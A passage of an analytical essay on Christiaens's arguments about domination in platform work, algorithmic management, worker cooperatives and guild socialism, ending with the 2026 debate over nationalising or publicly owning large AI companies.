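It is hard to tell when this is happening. Two couriers may get different offers because one is further away or because demand has changed in the last minute. The couriers can't check the reason, and outsiders usually can't either, so it is difficult to establish how common the practice is. Christiaens's case does not depend entirely on how common it is, because workers are dominated in Pettit's sense if a company can set anyone's pay in secret and nobody can challenge it, even while the company happens to pay everyone the same.

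Secret pay-setting and the separation of planning from execution are forms of what Christiaens calls relational domination, the direct power a platform has over the people who work through it. Structural domination, by contrast, comes from a labour market that offers few other ways to make a living. Many migrants with insecure residence papers turn to platforms because applying is easy, and some single parents need hours that no ordinary employer will give them. For these workers a platform may be the best job available, and for some it is effectively a monopsonist, the only buyer of their labour. Companies make matters worse by classing workers as self-employed, which often leaves them without the protections that help employees refuse bad terms.

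Platforms deepen this dependence by making it harder to leave. A driver with five years of excellent ratings generally cannot take them to a competitor. Uber has offered drivers loans and leases for new cars, repaid from their earnings on the app, so a driver who quits keeps the debt and loses the income meant to pay it. Uber has also used investors' money to keep fares low in new cities until competitors gave up. Christiaens reports that its base fare in New York fell from $6 in 2014 to $2.55 in April 2018, after it had gained a strong position. The lower fare alone does not prove that drivers were trapped, because Uber was still competing with Lyft in New York and may have cut fares for that reason.

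Relational and structural domination can occur separately. A student who delivers meals for pocket money has no say over the fee but can quit at any time. If a government guaranteed everyone a decent job, Ben could leave too, although the company would still write the rules for whoever stayed. If the company published its pay formula and let couriers vote on it, Ben would have some control over his work but still couldn't go a week without it.

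Christiaens's use of the word "domination" for the effects of a labour market is open to question, because Pettit defines domination as subjection to someone else's will, and a labour market has no will. It might be clearer to say that a poor labour market makes people easy to dominate. Christiaens's practical point would still hold, because a right to leave does little for people who can't find other work.

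### Beyond the platforms

The title of the first chapter of Christiaens's *Digital Working Lives*, "The Creeping Uberization of Work", suggests that methods from the gig economy are spreading to other jobs. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) agrees that employers increasingly use digital tools to check, direct and assess ordinary employees, but adds that little is known about how this affects their work.

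*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries. Interviewers called a random sample of mobile phone numbers in late 2024 and early 2025, and the results represent the working-age population. Employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37 per cent of EU workers, and software automatically allocates the working time of 24 per cent. Automatic evaluation, in which software assesses people's performance and rewards or penalises them, is less common.

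Algorithmic management has reached far beyond the gig economy, though a single survey cannot show whether it is still spreading. The 24 per cent also covers a wide range of cases. Using software to draw up a hospital rota is much milder than pricing each trip for each courier, as a platform does. Employees also may not always know whether a person or a program set their shifts.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of monitoring and algorithmic management methods they face. About 2 per cent are subject to all the methods in the survey. Another 7 per cent, many of them in transport, logistics and mining, have software that tracks their location and directs their work. Both groups report more stress and less autonomy and flexibility, much as Christiaens would expect. A further 9 per cent, most often in finance and insurance, have software that monitors their activity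 and evaluates their performance, but their working conditions do not seem significantly worse.

This last group is a problem for any general claim that digital surveillance exhausts workers. Perhaps an insurance clerk with a permanent contract and a marketable degree can tolerate a performance score that would frighten a courier, which would fit what Christiaens says about exits. The figures for transport and mining are not conclusive either. Those jobs were tiring and closely supervised long before algorithmic management, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the job itself.

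## Who should control platforms and AI at work

In 2022 the delivery company Deliveroo announced it was leaving the Netherlands. Its managers blamed weak demand, but a court had also just ruled that Deliveroo's couriers were employees, which made them more expensive. In January 2023 Helpling, a platform for domestic workers, filed for bankruptcy after a similar lawsuit. FNV, the largest Dutch trade union, welcomed this, arguing that a company that can't pay its workers properly shouldn't exist. Christiaens was less pleased, because the workers would now be unemployed or have to work off the books, where they would be more exposed to exploitation and sexual harassment.

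Martijn Muller and a few other Deliveroo couriers started a cooperative called BestellenBij, which Christiaens contrasts with Helpling to argue for platform cooperatives. He writes only that BestellenBij could take on the couriers Deliveroo had left behind. The case therefore shows that a cooperative can start up in the gap a platform leaves, but not how many people it can employ.

### Unions, exits and guilds

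Collective bargaining gives workers what Pettit calls antipower, the means to resist someone who has power over them. Suppose a union wins a minimum of €4.50 a trip for Ben, the courier who was behind on his rent. He earns more, but the company can still rewrite its software to send most orders to the fastest riders. A job guarantee, which Friedemann Bieber has suggested, would strengthen his position by making it easier to leave. Christiaens thinks both measures help but that neither amounts to self-government.

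This overstates the contrast with unions. A union can bargain over software as well as pay, and couriers with a veto over the ranking formula would already control much of their work. The Helpling case is a better argument, because a union can't bargain with a company that has left.

Christiaens takes a model of self-government from G.D.H. Cole, an English socialist whose main works on guilds date from the 1910s and early 1920s. The Fabians, a rival group of British socialists, wanted the state to own and plan industry. Cole objected that workers would then take orders from officials instead of managers. Under Cole's guild socialism, the workers in each factory would run it and elect delegates to a national guild, which would coordinate production and prices. The delegates would have to follow their voters' instructions. Guilds would also pool money to support members who lost their jobs,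 so that nobody would have to accept bad terms out of need.

In Cole's theory of representation, no member of parliament can speak for a voter as a courier, a tenant and a parent all at once. He wanted people to vote separately in the associations that deal with each part of their lives.

Cole expected unions and cooperatives to displace capitalist firms gradually, with revolution playing a fairly small part. Christiaens finds a modern version in India's Self-Employed Women's Association, which began as a union for poor women in the informal economy. It set up a cooperative bank when members had trouble getting loans, and later a mutual fund for health insurance. CoopCycle, a federation of local delivery cooperatives, comes closest to an online guild. It supplies the code and the programmers, and each local cooperative has the app adapted to its own needs.

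Stocksy United, a cooperative of stock photographers, illustrates Cole's hope that self-government would revive craftsmanship. Former owners of iStockphoto founded it because they regretted selling their company to Getty Images, after which the quality of the photographs dropped. Stocksy's members judge quality themselves and initially capped membership at 1,000. This suits Cole's ideal of craft, but a cooperative that turns most applicants away does nothing for the migrants who work through delivery apps because those apps accept almost anyone. The Indian association is much better evidence that poor workers can build such institutions.

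### Customers, competitors and new elites

Workers who set their own prices might overcharge, as medieval guilds were notorious for doing. Christiaens rejects two of Cole's replies to this worry. Cole said that workers wouldn't cheat customers because workers are customers too, but someone who builds cars need not own one. Cole also trusted that people are naturally inclined to serve their community, but there is little evidence for this.

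Christiaens prefers Cole's proposal that representatives of producers and consumers meet to agree on prices and standards. Signalise, a platform for sign-language interpreting, makes its deaf clients members of the cooperative. Fairbnb, an alternative to Airbnb, gives tourists and residents a say through municipal governments. Signalise is the more convincing case, since people who depend on interpreters have good reason to attend meetings. Someone who orders a pizza twice a month probably won't attend, and the couriers could then set the delivery fee more or less alone.

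A harder problem is that cooperatives have to compete. Rosa Luxemburg argued that workers who own a firm must either exploit themselves as a capitalist would or go out of business. Uber's subsidised fares make competing even harder. Christiaens therefore advises cooperatives to avoid competing directly with private platforms. He says they should press for stricter rules, such as employee status for gig workers, and enter a market when a private platform runs out of money or leaves.

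BestellenBij did this, and so did two organisations in Austin, Texas. Uber and Lyft left Austin in 2016 over a regulatory dispute, expecting drivers and passengers to complain until the city gave in. The city had prepared by investing in RideAustin, a non-profit, and ATX, a worker cooperative, and people quickly switched to them. Christiaens concludes that platform cooperatives are sustainable if they take over from private platforms instead of competing with them.

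The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Uber and Lyft came back in 2017, after they had lobbied the Texas government to overrule the city, and RideAustin closed in 2020. RideAustin was also a non-profit, so its success while it lasted is little evidence about worker ownership. Christiaens lists Juno among the cooperative alternatives to Uber, but Juno was an investor-backed company that had promised its drivers shares. Its owners sold it to a competitor in 2017, and it shut down two years later. The strategy would also raise costs for cooperatives. If employee status makes couriers too expensive for Deliveroo, a cooperative that obeys the same law has to pay them as employees too, without Deliveroo's investors.

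Christiaens accepts that most cooperatives need public money and favourable rules, and points to Barcelona, where the city funds and supports local cooperatives. Needing this support makes cooperatives dependent on whoever wins the next election. Cole became more pessimistic after the British builders' guild collapsed, and decided the state would have to nationalise companies before guilds could run them.

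The third danger is that a few members gain control of the cooperative. The sociologist Robert Michels claimed in 1911 that democratic organisations end up in the hands of a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Critics often cite Mondragon, a very large Spanish cooperative where managers gradually gained power over the other workers. Delivery cooperatives are especially vulnerable because only a few members can write software.

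Against this, Christiaens cites a systematic review by Unterrainer and colleagues, who found that fewer than 10 per cent of cooperatives degenerate as critics predict. Most stay democratic or recover after a lapse. This is the best evidence in the article, but it concerns cooperatives in general, and the gap between programmers and couriers may be harder to close than the gap between managers and machinists. Christiaens recommends rotating people through the powerful jobs and giving workers formal ways to contest decisions. Christiaens also wants members to feel committed, and even suggests that cooperatives make this a condition of hiring. That would exclude single parents who need flexible hours and have no evenings free for meetings.

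Christiaens has since come to defend Michels. *Plebeian Democracy in the Workplace*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that Michels thought institutions could counterbalance an elite by empowering ordinary people. The political theorist Camila Vergara calls this plebeian democracy. In a more recent article, *Plebeian cooperativism*, Christiaens proposes that cooperatives organise permanent conflict between managers and the rank and file. In a delivery cooperative, for instance, a panel of couriers chosen by lot might suspend any change to the dispatch software until everyone had voted on it. This is more realistic than hoping for commitment, because it works even if the programmers are ambitious and most couriers are busy.

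### Workers' own tools on Mechanical Turk

In the 2024 article on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the small tasks include labelling data to train AI, Christiaens argues that workers who own nothing can also influence technology. Christiaens also objects that many philosophers writing about the future of work propose a basic income or a shorter working week to soften the effects of automation, as if nobody could choose which machines companies build.

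Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher who studied French factories in the 1950s, thought that managers faced a contradiction. They tried to plan every task, but they could never know everything the workers knew, and a factory where people did only as they were told would run badly. Workers made up for bad plans by talking to one another outside official channels. The small groups that formed this way were seldom political, but in a dispute they could organise resistance or use the machines for their own purposes, for example by stopping an assembly line at a point where a few people can halt everyone's work.

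Christiaens finds the same struggle on Mechanical Turk. Amazon's software deals with each worker separately, but the workers, who live all over the world, have formed online communities and made "counter-technologies" to regain some control. One well-known example, Turkopticon, lets workers review the clients who post tasks and warn one another about those who don't pay. It grew out of a 2008 exercise in which researchers asked workers to imagine a bill of rights for themselves.

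Such tools make it hard to claim that technology develops by its own logic, but they give workers limited power. A worker who reads a bad review of a client can avoid that client, but Amazon still decides whether clients may refuse to pay. By Christiaens's own standard, this is antipower, which they found insufficient when unions provided it.

### From cooperatives to public ownership of AI

In a statement for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, Christiaens doubts whether cooperatives suit every part of the digital economy. Large AI systems might need to be nationalised, or governed by citizen councils or appointed experts. One obvious reason is that couriers could never pay to train a leading language model, even though they can share the cost of an app.

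In *Nationalize AI!*, Christiaens (2024) argues for nationalisation as a way to democratise AI. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, AI is transforming work, but workers have little or no input into which applications companies develop and use.

Christiaens explains more fully why private owners choose the wrong technology in *Karl Marx’ technologiekritiek in tijden van AI* (2025), a Dutch article on Marx's critique of technology. On this reading of Marx, managers and workers fight over who coordinates the work, and investors tend to fund inventions that weaken workers by replacing them or making their skills unnecessary. Marx did not conclude that workers should reject machines. If they had more control over how companies finance, design and introduce technology, they could steer its development to serve them.

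A translation agency might choose between two programs. One produces a rough translation that a cheaper editor can correct. The other looks up terms and earlier translations for an experienced translator, who still does the translating. Both could improve the agency's output, but the first also lets the owner replace a translator who asks for a raise, so on this theory it will attract more investment. The theory is plausible as a tendency but difficult to test, because programs that save labour usually also appeal to customers and investors on price.

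Christiaens has also come to take the technology itself more seriously. In the Mechanical Turk article, Christiaens called predictions of mass unemployment probably exaggerated and suggested that they serve to discipline workers who want higher pay. A year later, the article on Marx described language models as an imminent threat to the livelihoods of knowledge workers. The two claims are compatible, since a translator can lose most of their income even if there is no mass unemployment.

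Christiaens states the political conclusion most sharply in *How to Reanimate Rotting Brains in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay for Critical Legal Thinking. Christiaens worries that people who hand their reasoning over to chatbots will lose the ability to reason without them, and that the European Commission's answer, retraining workers, leaves the power of the chatbots' owners untouched. Christiaens quotes a 2010 speech by the investor Peter Thiel, who called technology an "incredible alternative to politics", and infers that weakening people's thinking is part of the purpose of systems like ChatGPT. One investor's speech, twelve years before ChatGPT came out, is weak evidence of what its designers intended. The argument from domination doesn't need this claim about intent, because people who think with a system are at its owners' mercy if nobody can stop the owners from altering it.

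As an alternative, Christiaens calls for a "Cybersyn 2.0", a new version of Project Cybersyn, the computer system that Salvador Allende's socialist government began building in Chile in the early 1970s. Soviet planners had failed partly because factory figures were out of date by the time they reached the government. Cybersyn was meant to connect factories directly. Each factory would decide how much to produce, and the system would calculate the effect on the rest of the economy and suggest adjustments, which the factories could negotiate. Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in 1973, so we don't know whether factories would have bargained as equals or ministries would have used the data to give them orders.

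Christiaens also gave three conference talks on the subject in 2025: *Democratizing AI at Work* in Prague in February, *Democratizing Workplace AI as General Intellect* in Eindhoven in June, and *Abolish Private Ownership over Large Language Models* in Aarhus in October.

### The state as owner

Cole's objection to the Fabians applies to all of this, as does Castoriadis's criticism of the Soviet Union, which Christiaens retells in the Mechanical Turk article. Castoriadis argued that the Bolsheviks nationalised industry but kept Frederick Taylor's methods, with party officials as the planners, and that at best a worker could be promoted into management.

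Cole's later view, in which the state takes ownership and guilds run the work, offers a way around this. It is fairly clear who belongs to a factory's guild, but a language model affects the engineers who build it, the people who label its data, and the translators and clerks whose employers buy it. Their interests conflict, since engineers might vote for a more capable model that puts translators out of work. Cole's principle of separate votes for separate roles suggests giving each group its own council, but someone, probably the state, would still have to settle disputes between them.

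Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private control concentrates enough power to threaten democratic institutions. This supports Christiaens in emphasizing domination more than the distribution of profits, but it is also a reason to be careful about which government receives the power.

A separate debate began in the United States in the summer of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed transferring 50 per cent of the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. In *Should big A.I. be publicly owned?*, Sanders asks who will own and benefit from AI, and mentions the fear that systems smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results. Christiaens does not appear to have written about catastrophic risk or about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

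One supporter of the plan, Dustin Guastella, warns in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the AI boom may be a bubble whose collapse the government would have to deal with anyway. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the blog Schneier on Security, proposes turning the failed companies into national laboratories under democratic control, which would be the BestellenBij strategy on a much larger scale.

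Socialists disagree about whether ownership would change much. A contributor to Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) points out that even Donald Trump has argued for a large government stake. The contributor wants to start with the people AI affects and how deeply it affects them. The same article reports Cecilia Rikap's objection that American nationalisation would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models. Christiaens's readers in Belgium and the Netherlands also face a practical problem, because their governments can't nationalise OpenAI, and a model owned by the American state would be no more accountable to workers there than a private one.

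European governments could build their own model, much as Chile tried to build Cybersyn. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) describes a similar plan for the United States, a "public option" that public institutions would develop and run alongside the private models, with taxes to share out the companies' gains. The argument against Sanders's fund is that governments go easy on companies they profit from. Schneier on Security gives the example of Norway, where dependence on such profits has held back action on climate change. If Christiaens is right about Marx, investors prefer to fund software that weakens workers' bargaining power, and a state that relies on the dividends would have the same reason to prefer it.

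The free-market R Street Institute predicts in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that such control would bring cronyism and bureaucrats who protect existing procedures. Castoriadis had a similar fear of bureaucracy, but he wanted workers to replace the officials, while R Street wants competing companies to do so.

The strongest objection comes from Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that AI exists to cheapen labour and will do so whoever owns it. Christiaens believes that workers can redirect technology. This is easy to accept for a delivery app, because couriers can delete a ranking rule. But a language model threatens translators because it can translate, and no new owner can remove that ability without removing most of what makes the model useful. Translators would therefore need a say in how employers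 use the model.

Public ownership of an AI developer does not give workers a say in how their employers use its software. If the state owned half of OpenAI, an insurance company could still buy OpenAI's model to score its clerks, who would have no more control over that decision than before. The clerks would need rights inside the insurance company, such as a vote before management introduces the software, and a government could grant those rights without nationalising any company.
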